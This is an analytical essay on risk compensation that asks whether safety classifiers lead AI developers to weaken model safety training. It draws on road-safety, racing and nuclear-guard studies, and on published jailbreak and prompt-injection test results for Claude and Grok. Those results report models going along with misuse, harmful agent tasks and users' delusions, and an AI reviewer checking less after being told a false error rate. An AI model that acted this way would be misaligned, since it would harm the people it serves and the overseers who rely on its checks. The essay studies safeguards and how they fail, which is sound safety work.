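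Researchers in Munich randomly assigned taxi drivers to cabs with and without anti-lock brakes, so careful drivers choosing safer cars could not skew the results. They collected accident data from 1981 to 1983 and data on driving and attitudes in 1985 and 1986. The two groups had about the same overall crash rate but different kinds of crashes. *Improved safety through improved technical measures* reports six ways in which drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer.

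Equal crash rates alone wouldn't prove compensation, because drivers may also fail to use antilock brakes properly. Two other experiments looked at driving directly. On a test track, drivers who had practised with antilock brakes on wet surfaces chose to go slightly faster, and needed the same distance for an emergency stop as drivers with standard brakes. Researchers also filmed 213 taxis on the road to Oslo airport. *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes* (1997) reports that taxis with antilock brakes followed the car in front more closely but didn't go faster.

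The US road-safety agency NHTSA did not find this effect. It lent people instrumented cars for two months, with antilock brakes for one month and ordinary brakes for the other, and found no significant difference in speed, following distance, lane changes or anything else it measured. One plausible explanation is that the drivers had different motives. A taxi driver on the way to an airport is in a hurry and earns more by arriving sooner, while the people in NHTSA's cars had less to gain and presumably knew that the car was recording them.

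### Racing drivers

Racing drivers have a far stronger motive than taxi drivers, and racing is easier to study than ordinary traffic. Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers' Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015) explains that NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series, is suitable for study because the cars are similar, the safety equipment is compulsory, the drivers are all highly skilled, and races mostly take place in the dry.

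Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, used NASCAR race and accident data from 1972 to 1993 and found that a 10% improvement in car safety was associated with about 2% more reckless driving. To check that newcomers weren't producing this result, they also followed five drivers with long careers, including Richard Petty. These drivers had more accidents as cars became safer.

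If those figures mean a 10% lower chance of injury per accident and 2% more accidents, injuries fall by 8.2% instead of 10%, so the extra accidents offset about 18% of the reduction. Sobel and Nesbit likewise concluded that the extra recklessness wasn't enough to increase injuries.

Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, studied a major rule change. According to Ross (2009), in *More Peltzman Effects in NASCAR*, the change concerned the HANS device, which restrains the driver's head and neck. Pope and Tollison found more accidents on the track after the change, and more danger to spectators and pit crews, whom the device does not protect. In data from 662 races between 1994 and 2013, drivers responded somewhat more strongly than Sobel and Nesbit had found, with up to 3.8% more recklessness for a 10% improvement in safety.

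The drivers themselves were still much better off. ABC News' *Crashing Lessons From NASCAR* reported that accidents became more common over five years in which NASCAR cushioned its walls and strengthened its seats, but injuries fell and nobody died in 3,000 crashes. In Formula One, by contrast, *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimated that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average, implying that riskier driving offset the entire safety benefit.

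Compensation therefore appears more consistently in racing than in ordinary driving, even if NASCAR's offset is no larger than those in some road studies. The formal explanation is competition, which pushes each rival to trade safety gains for performance. Commuters gain only a few minutes by driving faster, and speed limits and traffic constrain them. Many may also not know which safety features their cars have, whereas racing drivers know what protects them. Measurement may explain part of the difference too, since small changes in behaviour are easier to see when the cars, drivers and weather stay much the same.

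Leading AI developers are more like racing drivers than commuters because they have close rivals, know their own equipment, and gain a lot from being slightly ahead. The NASCAR evidence is therefore probably a better guide to their behavior than the seat-belt studies, and it suggests that they will compensate, but only partly.

A racing driver risks his own life, which somewhat limits how much risk he will take, but when a criminal misuses an AI model, most of the victims are outsiders, like the spectators and pit crew at a race. A classifier protects outsiders only from the kinds of harm it screens for. If it leads the developer to release a stronger model sooner, outsiders face more danger from the model's other uses with no added protection, as pedestrians did in Peltzman's account.

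### The case against the idea

Critics say that people invoke risk compensation far more often than the evidence warrants, usually to argue against a safety rule. Slate's *The Insidious Idea About "Safety" That Keeps Putting Us in Danger* groups it with other arguments that any attempt to fix a problem will make it worse. Such arguments suit people who want to leave things as they are, and according to the article, this one fits well with a belief in unrestrained markets. In 2014, for example, California repealed a law requiring food workers to wear gloves, on the grounds that gloves gave workers a false sense of security.

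The same dispute has arisen in public health. *Give PrEP a chance* argues for moving on from the concept of risk compensation altogether in the debate over PrEP, medicine taken in advance to prevent HIV. It points out that later work showed Peltzman's founding results to be wrong. Road-safety researchers Brian O'Neill and Allan Williams wrote in 1998 that studies had repeatedly refuted the hypothesis.

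Some of the disagreement comes from confusing risk compensation with risk homeostasis, which Gerald Wilde proposed in 1982. Homeostasis is the much stronger claim that people adjust their behaviour until they return to a preferred level of risk, which would offset nearly 100% of the benefit of every safety measure. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn*, a study of the Covid pandemic, tested the two claims separately. People stood closer to someone wearing a mask, but the compensation was at most partial.

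The critics are right to reject homeostasis. American road deaths per person fell by more than half between the 1960s and 2012, which couldn't have happened if drivers always used up their extra safety. But the racing results and the Oslo taxis are evidence against the stronger claim that compensation never happens. An AI company that dislikes a proposed rule on classifiers could argue that classifiers breed complacency, but the road evidence wouldn't support abandoning a safeguard for that reason alone.

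### When to expect compensation

James Hedlund, in a lecture to an injury-prevention conference published in 2000, described compensation as people "using up" their added safety through riskier behaviour. He proposed four conditions for it, and Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid gives a rule of thumb for each. By these rules, people won't compensate for a measure if they don't notice it, if it doesn't affect them, if they have no motive to change, or if someone else controls what they do. The rules don't imply that people will compensate whenever all four conditions hold.

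A developer will almost certainly notice a classifier that it built. Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid gives brakes and studded tyres as examples of very visible measures, because the driver feels the difference at once. A developer gets similar feedback when its score improves on a whole-system test, which is a safety test of the product with all its guardrails on. But a deployer that doesn't know the model provider has improved its classifier has no reason to drop its own checks.

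The effect condition is about whether the measure changes how people work or how safe they feel. In an AI company, this may depend on a person's role. Managers who look only at whole-system results will feel safer once the classifier is added. Staff who test the model alone, with the external guardrails switched off, will see the same weaknesses as before. If the managers decide when to release, that decision will depend on their impression rather than the testers'.

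Motive varies most from company to company. Every developer has some reason to cut back on safety training, if only to save computation and staff time. A developer has a motive to release sooner only if it had been holding back, as in the economic models. Moral hazard is another motive, and it has nothing to do with the classifier. Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, studied the 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998 and found that car insurance increased traffic deaths. Insurance doesn't make a car safer, so the increase was due to moral hazard. An observer could easily mistake moral hazard in an AI company for an effect of the classifier.

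Drivers have plenty of control, because the police rarely enforce traffic laws strictly. Developers also have plenty, since they decide how to train their models and largely decide when to release them. A rule setting a minimum score on model-only tests would limit how far a company could relax safety training, but it would not stop the company from using the classifier to justify an earlier release.

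### More guards and less security

People in a company depend on each other's work, so safety can erode without anyone choosing more risk. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States rushed to put more guards at its nuclear sites. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards could make the sites less secure. He treated guards as a form of redundancy, the use of spare components so that a system survives when one fails, and gave three reasons why redundancy can go wrong.

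Redundant safeguards can fail through common-mode error, a single fault that disables all of them together. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, gives the example of a DC-10 airliner whose redundant hydraulic lines all ran through the same part of the fuselage. An accident destroyed that part, and the plane lost every line. With guards, the danger is a traitor, and each new guard adds another chance of hiring one. In AI, the equivalent would be a jailbreak that fools both the model and its classifier. The two may share blind spots if the developer trains the classifier on examples the model wrote.

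Social shirking means doing less because you expect others to cover for you. Norman's example is NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed in 2004, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down. More than 100 people had reviewed the craft, and Norman suspects that the mistake survived partly because there were so many reviewers. At an AI company, the people who train the model might leave a hard problem to the classifier team, while the classifier team assumes that the model will refuse most bad requests. Each safeguard would then crowd out work on the other, without anyone having decided that it should.

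Sagan's remaining reason, overcompensation, is risk compensation by managers. Because they feel secure, they run more dangerous facilities or run facilities harder. Norman adds that conscientious workers defeat security measures that get in the way of their jobs, for instance by propping open a locked door with a waste basket.

Matthew Bunn, then at Harvard's Kennedy School, accepted these mechanisms but asked how strong they are. In one illustration, Sagan supposed that a lone guard is 75% effective and that each added guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness, which makes a force of six useless. Bunn's *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004) showed that this result depends on subtracting a fixed amount for each guard. If each added guard instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, the force never collapses. If the multiplier is 0.95, more guards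 are almost always better. Bunn also tried a case in which a lone guard is nearly useless and guards make each other more effective up to a force of ten, after which each addition lowers effectiveness slightly. The table shows all four cases, with total effectiveness calculated as the chance that at least one guard succeeds.

| Guards | Each addition subtracts 15 points | Each addition multiplies by 0.85 | Each addition multiplies by 0.95 | Guards first strengthen each other |
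|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 10% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% | 23% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% | 37% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% | 82% |
| 15 | 0% | 70% | over 99% | over 99% |

No public data show which column is right. Bunn thought the subtractive version implausible, because many sites around the world use large guard forces and their managers evidently don't think the guards are useless. He also had reasons to expect guards to strengthen each other. Guards at some American plants had told interviewers that they would probably run from an attack because they were hopelessly outgunned, and a bigger force might stay and fight. A bigger force would also be less vulnerable to a single traitor, who would be a disaster among five guards but not among twenty.

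Bunn also objected that a guard force doesn't have a single level of effectiveness, because a force that easily beats three attackers may lose to ten. A classifier's false negative rate is likewise measured against particular attacks, so a low rate on last year's jailbreaks is weak evidence of a low rate on next year's. Bunn proposed learning from mock attacks on real sites, designed by people outside the guard force because guards are unlikely to take seriously the idea that they shirk.

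*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) tests Sagan's mechanisms in a computer simulation. An earlier conference version gives the details. Two facilities need ten guards between them and have eight, so security starts at 80% of the desired level, and managers keep hiring until they think it has reached 100%. When the simulation included only the insider threat, security improved at first and then fell, because the managers hired more guards than they could supervise and attackers could infiltrate the force. The managers responded by hiring even more guards. When the simulation included only shirking, the managers reached their target, but with more guards than they should have needed.

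Overcompensation alone didn't make the system backfire either. The simulated managers opened new facilities when they felt secure and used existing ones less when they didn't, so the number of guards and facilities grew together while security stayed close to the target. When insiders were also a threat, overcompensation reduced the damage, because the managers cut back once they saw serious trouble. Over a longer run of six years, though, the system kept expanding until infiltration could bring it down, no matter how weak the attackers were at the start.

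This result is milder than Trammell's because the managers in Ghaffarzadegan's model aim for a fixed level of security and adjust whenever they fall short, while Trammell's lab will give up some chance of survival for more capability.

They can correct course because they learn how secure they really are after a delay of only a few months. An AI developer may not learn this, because although it sees the jailbreaks that its testers find and users report, someone who gets help with a cyberattack has no reason to report it. Ghaffarzadegan measures security as the ratio of the guards' strength to the strength needed, so ten facilities that meet the target ratio count as equally secure as two, although attackers have five times as many places to try. An AI company that judged itself by the share of harmful requests it blocks would likewise overlook the added risk of a wider release.

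### When nothing has gone wrong yet

People can also become less careful without any new safeguard. Building Speed reported that by 2015 only eight of NASCAR's full-time drivers had been racing in 2001, when a driver last died in one of its top series, and raised the concern that people in the sport were forgetting the danger. If drivers became more reckless after 2001, the reason might be safer cars, but it might also be the absence of deaths.

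The sociologist Diane Vaughan named the organisational version of this the normalisation of deviance in her study of the Space Shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart after launch in 1986. In the years before, engineers had found that hot gas was eroding the O-ring seals in the shuttle's rocket boosters. Each safe flight made the erosion look more acceptable, until those who wanted to delay a launch had to prove that it was unsafe. The people who approved the launch sincerely believed that it was safe, so nobody had to weigh the risk and decide to take it.

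Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that AI companies are vulnerable to the same drift. They identify four conditions behind past disasters, all of which they see in AI: pressure to produce, false assurance from earlier successes, structures that keep safety information from the people in charge, and outside oversight that loses its independence. When a model passes its tests and is released without incident, that becomes evidence that the tests are adequate, and then a reason to release the next model under the same standard.

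Barkett and colleagues' account of the Boeing 737 MAX comes closest to an external guardrail. Boeing wanted bigger engines on an old airframe, which changed how the plane handled. It added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down in certain conditions, instead of designing a new aircraft. Boeing then expanded what MCAS could do while letting it depend on a single sensor, judging each change acceptable. The software caused two fatal crashes, in 2018 and 2019. Barkett and colleagues treat this as normalisation, but it also fits risk compensation, because the added software let Boeing keep the riskier design.

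Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their cases show how drift works but not how often it ends badly. They chose disasters that had been thoroughly investigated, and companies that drift without a disaster leave no inquiry behind. The signs of drift they see in AI, such as safety researchers resigning and companies rewriting their safety policies, could also come from organisations that are learning. They suggest checking whether a company's policy changes follow new safety findings, which would point to learning, or competitive events such as a rival's release, which would point to drift.

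The same approach could help separate drift from risk compensation. If a classifier causes the change, safety training or release standards should loosen soon after a company adds it, and companies without one shouldn't change in the same way. Drift should be slower and affect companies with and without classifiers. The test won't separate the two completely, because a classifier can also contribute to drift. It stops casual misuse, which gives a company a longer run of uneventful releases, and each of those makes the next one easier to approve.

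## Experiments on how people behave when a safety layer is present

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned AI developers to work with or without a guardrail and then measured how much safety work they did themselves, which would be the equivalent of the Munich study of taxi drivers. The nearest experiments put volunteers in a mock AI race, or gave them privacy controls or an AI coding assistant.

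### A race without a guardrail

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online and paired them as rival companies developing a technology. In each round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice one and a half. Unsafe choices also paid more. Each player earned 1 unit if both chose safe and 2 if both chose unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds and nine on average. The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

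The winner risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in the game. A winner who had always chosen the unsafe option faced the maximum risk, and one who had chosen it half the time faced half the maximum. The maximum was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, and the game was otherwise the same. Every player had one rival and the same prize, and nobody had a guardrail.

The analysis covered 338 players. From the second round on, they chose the unsafe option 64.0% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, 55.8% when it was 60% and 56.4% when it was 90%. In the 90% group, a winner who chose the unsafe option at the average rate had about a 51% chance of losing everything. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted more caution at 90% than at 60%, but found no difference. Players' taste for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, didn't predict unsafe choices.

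Some of this risk-taking made financial sense. The table gives a player's expected earnings in a nine-round game against a rival who always chooses safe, calculated from the game's rules.

| Maximum risk | Always safe | Unsafe once | Always unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 103 | 49 |
| 90% | 59 | 99 | 12 |

One unsafe choice is enough to win the whole prize, and even in the 90% group it carries only a 10% risk of a setback. But if the rival also makes one, both have to take more risk to get ahead.

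Players seemed to follow their rivals. In the main analysis, the odds that a player chose the unsafe option were more than twice as high if the rival had just done so. The effect was smaller and only borderline significant in another analysis that allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout.

The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the title suggests. Players who were behind chose unsafe more often in some situations, but Fernández Domingos and Han looked for this pattern only after their original predictions had failed. In their fullest model, being ahead made players more cautious if both had chosen safe in the previous round. For players who had just chosen unsafe, the estimated effect was the opposite. The rules also encouraged players who were behind to take risks. Only a winner could suffer a setback, so players who expected to lose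 could choose unsafe without that risk. By contrast, an AI company's products can hurt people even when the company is behind its rivals.

The 10% group can stand in for companies with a strong safeguard, because the same unsafe choice was much less dangerous for them than for the 90% group. The average winner's risk was 50.8% in the 90% group, and it would have been 5.6% in the 10% group if players had behaved the same way in both. The 10% group's actual figure was 6.4% because its players chose unsafe more often, which offset about 2% of the risk reduction. The game could not have produced a large offset, because even players who always chose unsafe would have faced a 10% risk, an offset of about 10%. Players had no way to respond to lower risk by building something more dangerous, as the lab in Trammell's model does.

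Even the small difference between the groups may not be due to the risk level. The researchers added the 10% group later, and 69% of its members were from South Africa, compared with 43% of the 90% group. The difference was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for nationality and other personal characteristics. The experiment therefore provides some evidence about the motive to cut corners in a competition, but very little about how a guardrail would affect that motive.

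### Privacy controls

In *Misplaced Confidences*, Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein looked for a Peltzman effect in privacy by giving people a protection. In one of their three experiments, they asked 134 students ten yes-or-no questions about behaviour such as stealing, lying and taking drugs, and let them skip any question. One group knew that the researchers would publish whatever they answered. For other students, the researchers would publish the answers only if the student ticked a box.

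The protection of a tick box made students reveal more. The share of answers they allowed the researchers to publish was about 25 percentage points higher with a single box for the whole survey than with no box, and about 36 points higher with a box for each question. Everyone offered the single box ticked it. Some students also had to decide whether to release their gender, age and country of birth, which together make a person much easier to identify, and all of them agreed.

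Another of the experiments suggests that participants were responding more to a feeling of control than to the actual risk. In it, 132 students filled in a profile for a new campus networking site. The researchers told one group that they would publish every profile, and the other that they would publish a random half. The second group was safer, yet its members answered only 61.5% of the intrusive questions, against 80.8% in the first group. If people simply took more risk whenever they were safer, the second group would have revealed more.

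Brandimarte and colleagues compared how much each group wrote in reply to open-ended questions, to check whether students in the second group found answering less worthwhile because the profile might go unread. They found no significant difference. The gap in answering was also larger for intrusive questions than for harmless ones, which fits worry better than lack of effort.

The remaining experiment, with 200 students, also varied who would see the profiles. When publication was uncertain, students answered fewer intrusive questions if teaching staff would have access as well as other students. Staff access made much less difference when publication was certain. Brandimarte and colleagues think that control over publishing an answer distracts people from what others might do with it afterwards. AI developers could make a similar mistake, because a team may feel safer when it can adjust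 its classifier's threshold at any time, even though it can't control what new jailbreaks appear.

Those students were thinking about a website and a research bulletin, and people may treat chatbots differently. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, surveyed 354 Americans who used chatbots for emotional support. Each person read descriptions of four of nine privacy controls and rated how each would change their willingness to use a chatbot, how protected they would feel and how well the chatbot would support them. Participants' ratings of willingness increased most for controls that let them delete a conversation or an account.

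Feeling protected didn't always make people more willing to open up. Multifactor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity at login, made people feel about as protected as deletion did, but raised their willingness much less, partly because logging in is a nuisance to someone in distress. People felt least protected by an option to keep conversations out of AI training, which alerted some of them to a use of their data they hadn't thought about. They were least willing to open up when all processing stayed on their own device, and many didn't understand what that meant. This fits Hedlund's condition that people must notice a protection before they compensate for it. But Kwesi and colleagues measured what people said they would do in imagined situations, so we can't tell from the survey whether anyone would disclose more to a real chatbot.

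Guardrails can also annoy chatbot users. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 people rated 3,840 chatbot answers that ranged from flat refusals to full compliance. Vague, general answers drew less than half as many negative reactions as flat refusals. People liked full compliance best, even when the researchers had given them a harmful reason for asking. This gives developers a commercial reason to loosen their guardrails, but the study didn't measure whether users took more risks when a guardrail was present.

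### Programmers and AI assistants

Programmers resemble AI developers more than chatbot users do, because their carelessness can hurt other people. An AI coding assistant isn't a safeguard, so there is no expected risk reduction to offset. But a programmer may assume that the assistant has handled security, much as a training team might assume that the classifier will.

The best-known experiment is now mainly of historical interest. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 people, mostly students, security-related programming tasks and randomly chose 33 of them to have access to Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI. On four of the five tasks, those with the assistant wrote secure code less often. In the database task, 36% of them wrote code that let an attacker run their own database commands, compared with 7% of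 those without the assistant. On every task, the assisted group was also more confident, on average, that its code was secure.

The comparison group had only 14 people, so the results are fragile. When Perry and colleagues combined all the tasks and adjusted for experience, the effect on security narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056). Other early trials had mixed results. In one, 58 students using Codex made at most 10% more critical security errors. In another, with 25 people, GitHub Copilot improved security only on complex problems.

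A newer experiment used experienced programmers and a later model. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) asked 44 professionals to do one task with Copilot, then running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and a different task without it. On the harder task, 91% of those with Copilot produced working code, compared with 45% of those without. None of the code was fully secure, with or without Copilot, and Copilot made no significant difference to security.

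Overconfidence was common with or without the assistant. Only 8 of the 44 participants recognised that their unassisted code was insecure, and 3 recognised this in the code they wrote with Copilot. The difference is in the same direction as Perry and colleagues' result, but it could easily be due to chance. Some of the overconfidence that people attribute to AI was probably present before they used it.

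Although participants knew that the researchers would assess security, only two deliberately raised it with Copilot. When Mousavi and colleagues later asked Copilot to review the saved sessions for security, it corrected 13 of 14 cases in which the code used an outdated encryption standard or failed to specify one. It did much worse on some other errors, so this easy check would have helped but would not have made all the code safe.

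In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) found much the same when they interviewed 15 professional engineers and watched them write code with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the engineers mentioned security in their first request to the model, including some who had just described the relevant weakness in the interview. The researchers concluded that engineers had moved their security thinking from writing code to reviewing it, where it competes with deadlines. A similar shift in an AI company would leave safety to a final test of the finished product. But the study had no comparison group, so it can't show that the assistants caused the change. Stronger models have since replaced all those used in these studies and may write safer code without being asked.

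*Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers' Security Behavior* (Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini, 2025) reports the experiment closest to giving developers a safeguard. The researchers gave 76 freelance developers a password-storage task and tested security prompts, warnings about insecure AI suggestions, and official guidelines. The developers often trusted bad advice from a version of ChatGPT that the researchers had manipulated, according to Bappy and colleagues' summary, but the prompts and guidelines reduced insecure code. In a lab study, *The AI tool can't make it any worse* (Yardim, Serafini and colleagues, 2026), developers using AI put convenience ahead of security unless explicitly told to write secure code.

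These protections work by getting the developer to take more care, whereas a classifier does part of the safety work itself, which gives its owner a reason to do less. The password experiment therefore did not test whether a safety layer crowds out other safety work. It does suggest that a company could limit the problem by giving its training team an explicit safety target for the model without the classifier.

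None of these programming experiments varied how reliable people believed the AI to be. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) did, but with an AI model as the checker. It asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 to review drafts written by another AI, and counted how often the model looked up the original figures. Nine lookups were enough to check everything, and the reviewer made about seven fewer when its instructions put the error rate at 3% instead of the true 30%. Adding an instruction to treat claims about past accuracy as unverified didn't help, and the misinformed reviewer still let through more errors, by 17.5 percentage points. The experiment used only 40 drafts, and an AI reviewer's reaction is weak evidence about people. It is more relevant to companies that have AI models check each other's work, since an overstated claim about one safeguard could weaken another without any employee becoming careless.

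### What these experiments leave untested

The participants were individuals, mostly students or strangers recruited online, whereas people with different jobs shape a company's decisions. A release manager may want to use the classifier to ship sooner while the safety team argues against it. No experiment included such disagreements, or the lawyers and regulators who might affect their outcome. A company could therefore compensate either more or less than the participants did.

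The stakes were also small. Players in the race received £2 for taking part and could earn at most £5 more. Mousavi and colleagues paid their programmers 100 Australian dollars whether or not they finished the tasks. An AI company that releases a model months ahead of a rival could gain far more, and lose far more if the model causes a disaster. Larger rewards and larger losses would have opposite effects on risk-taking, so these experiments can't show which effect would be stronger.

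The participants also bore most of whatever risk there was. A setback in the race hurt only the winner, and the students gave away their own secrets. The programmers' insecure code could have harmed other people, but nobody used it. A classifier that blocks help with biological weapons mainly protects strangers, and people may be more willing to risk strangers' safety than their own money or privacy.

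Exposure was also short, at about 20 minutes in the race and an hour or two for the programmers. That is too little time for a team to go through a year of uneventful releases and conclude that a safeguard seems to be working, or to build its budget around it. A trial that randomly assigned a classifier to real development teams would use the right people and more realistic stakes, but it would have to run for months to detect those slower changes.

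## Published safety tests: is the model itself less safe behind a classifier?

Companies publish safety results with each new model, usually in a document called a model card or system card. These results are the best public record of how well companies train their models to be safe. If classifiers crowd out safety training, a model's own refusals should get worse after its developer starts using a classifier. Published results from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI show no steady decline, but most of these results couldn't reveal one, because the companies keep changing their tests and rarely report the model's results separately from those of its guardrails.

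### What safety training adds to Claude

The original *Constitutional Classifiers* paper (Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, January 2025) reports a test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet against 5,681 jailbreak attempts of kinds kept out of the classifiers' training data. Claude alone blocked 14% of them. Adding the classifiers raised this to over 95%, with only a small increase in refusals.

Anthropic built its classifiers in response to Claude's weakness against jailbreaks. When the team ran the test in which the model blocked only 14% of jailbreaks, Claude was usually deployed without a classifier and relied on safety training alone. The low block rate therefore can't be explained by Anthropic neglecting safety training because it had a classifier.

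The jailbreaks were also unusually hard to resist. The team had discarded any attempt that failed against a version of Claude with no safety training, so that version would have answered nearly all of them. Safety training reduced that share to 86%.

Another experiment in the paper tried to separate the effects of the layers. Anthropic had offered up to $15,000 to outsiders who could get a guarded Claude to answer ten questions about dangerous weapons. The team ran a random tenth of their prompts against four set-ups, counting an attack as successful if the answer had at least half the detail that an unrestricted model would give.

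| Set-up | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude without safety training | about 16% |
| Claude with safety training | about 14% |
| Safety training and an input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training, input classifier and output classifier | 0.5% |

Safety training stopped roughly one in eight of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, much as in the larger test. The classifiers stopped about 96% of the rest. Even the model without safety training gave few useful answers, probably because the attackers had reworded their questions so heavily to get past the safeguards.

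The paper reports no result for Claude without safety training behind both classifiers, which would show how much the training adds once the classifiers are in place. If the layers fail independently, the success rate would be about 0.57% instead of 0.5%. Abandoning safety training would then offset only about half a percent of the classifiers' benefit against these attackers, and a test of the whole system would barely detect the change. This estimate applies only to people who were paid to break the system. Safety training helps much more against someone who simply asks for something harmful.

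The paper's most impressive result, about 4,700 hours of human attacks without a universal jailbreak (one that works on nearly every question in a subject), comes from a prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. The later version, which had a low refusal rate, was tested with automated attacks instead. So the evidence that the classifiers resist determined people comes from a different system than the evidence that they refuse little ordinary traffic.

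Cunningham and colleagues narrowed that gap in January 2026. Their final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a trial that ran alongside the product, and attackers spent over 1,700 hours on it without finding a universal jailbreak. It used about 40 times less computation than their baseline, which itself used 50% more than the previous generation. The saving against the older classifiers is therefore nearer 27-fold, which fits Anthropic's figure of 1% extra computation for the new system. Expert attackers outside the bounty programme did break an intermediate version, though only with a lot of effort and automated tools.

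Partway through its comparisons, the team switched from guarding Claude Sonnet 3.7 to guarding Claude Opus 4, assuming that the choice of model matters little. The results don't show whether that assumption is right. Attackers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the older set-up and 2 in 226,000 against the newer one. At the old rate, one would expect about four in the newer set-up, so finding two could easily be luck.

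If the guarded model's training hardly affects the result, a company has little reason to spend more time on that training, at least for this threat. A company that makes this choice isn't necessarily complacent, though. Sharma and colleagues had tried training Claude on successful attacks and found that what it learned didn't carry over reliably, for instance from ordinary text to code. They still recommended further defences alongside the classifiers.

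### A year of Grok model cards

xAI, which makes the Grok models, released Grok 4 in July 2025 without any system card, as Nolan reported for *Fortune* in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (2025). A card followed in August. The later cards are unusually useful because one of them gives separate scores for the model and for the filter that screens its inputs.

| Model and date of card | Answers harmful requests | Answers under jailbreak | Goes along with harmful agent tasks | Filter misses, biology | Filter misses, chemistry |
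|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, August 2025 | 0% | 0% | 14% | not given | not given |
| Grok 4 Fast, September 2025 | 0% | 0% | 8% | not given | not given |
| Grok 4.1, November 2025 | 7% | 2% | 14% | 3%, or 20% under prompt injection | 0%, or 12% under prompt injection |
| Grok 4.20, April 2026 | 0% | 1% | 30% | not given | not given |
| Grok 4.5, July 2026 | 1.1% | 0.73% | not given | not given | not given |
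| Grok 4.6, August 2026 | 0.93% | 0.04% | not given | not given | not given |

Where xAI tested a model in more than one mode, the figures are for its reasoning mode. The Grok 4.20 figures are for a single agent. Prompt injection means adding text to an input to take control of the system that reads it.

A change in the test may explain most of the apparent worsening of Grok's refusals in the table in November 2025, when xAI introduced what it called a new and more robust filter. While preparing the *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), xAI discovered that it had been scoring earlier models only on the English prompts in a set that covers six languages. It corrected the error and warned readers not to compare the results.

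The early scores also reflect both training and the system prompt, the standing instructions placed ahead of every conversation. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports that Grok 4 refused far more harmful requests when its system prompt contained the refusal policy, and xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) describes the same arrangement. A 0% score therefore describes a model with the refusal policy in its system prompt.

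In the jailbreak column, xAI's figures for Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20 include only requests that the model answered under a jailbreak but would otherwise have refused. Grok 4.1's 2% in that column is therefore in addition to its 7% without a jailbreak, and doesn't mean that the model behaves better under attack.

Grok 4.1's 7% and the filter's 3% can't be multiplied to estimate that about 0.2% of harmful requests succeed, because the two rates come from different sets of questions. The 7% covers all kinds of crime, while the filter scores cover only restricted knowledge of biology and chemistry. xAI's filters at the time looked for a few subjects, including biological and chemical weapons, self-harm and child sexual abuse. They would not have checked a request for help with fraud, so refusal would have depended on the model's own training.

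The cards became less informative after that. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) states that the filter refuses almost all direct requests for restricted knowledge, but it gives no figure and doesn't mention prompt injection, so a reader can't tell whether the 20% miss rate improved. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) and *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) attribute refusals to a combination of safety training, system prompts and, in some cases, filters. The last two rows of the table may therefore include the filters' effect, so their small numbers are weak evidence about the model itself.

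The Grok 4.20 model card offers a better comparison. xAI ran the same automated audit on three of its models, using another AI system to invent scenarios that pressed each one to misbehave. In chat, Grok 4 cooperated with misuse 19% of the time, Grok 4.1 33% and Grok 4.20 14%. The card doesn't state whether any filters were running.

A general drift towards pleasing the user explains the rise in cooperation from 19% to 33% better than crowding out does. The timing fits crowding out, since the new chemistry filter arrived with Grok 4.1, but Grok 4 already had filters, and cooperation fell below 19% in Grok 4.20, which had them too. Grok 4.1, which xAI had designed for more natural conversation, also gave in to users' mistaken beliefs more often (19%, up from 7%) and went along with their delusions twice as often (8%, up from 4%). A chemistry filter could not explain those two changes.

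Grok 4.20 did worse than Grok 4 when acting as an agent, that is, taking a series of actions towards a goal. Prompt injections succeeded against it 33% of the time, compared with 2% for Grok 4. It also complied with 30% of harmful tasks such as fraud or harassment, about twice Grok 4's rate. The biology and chemistry filters don't cover these tasks, so xAI had no reason to train less for these tasks because of them. xAI's audit points instead to Grok 4.20 following system prompts more closely than its predecessors, including prompts that encourage misuse. xAI had also changed its safety training to teach the model to reason about the refusal policy before answering, which is hard to reconcile with the company leaving refusals to its filter.

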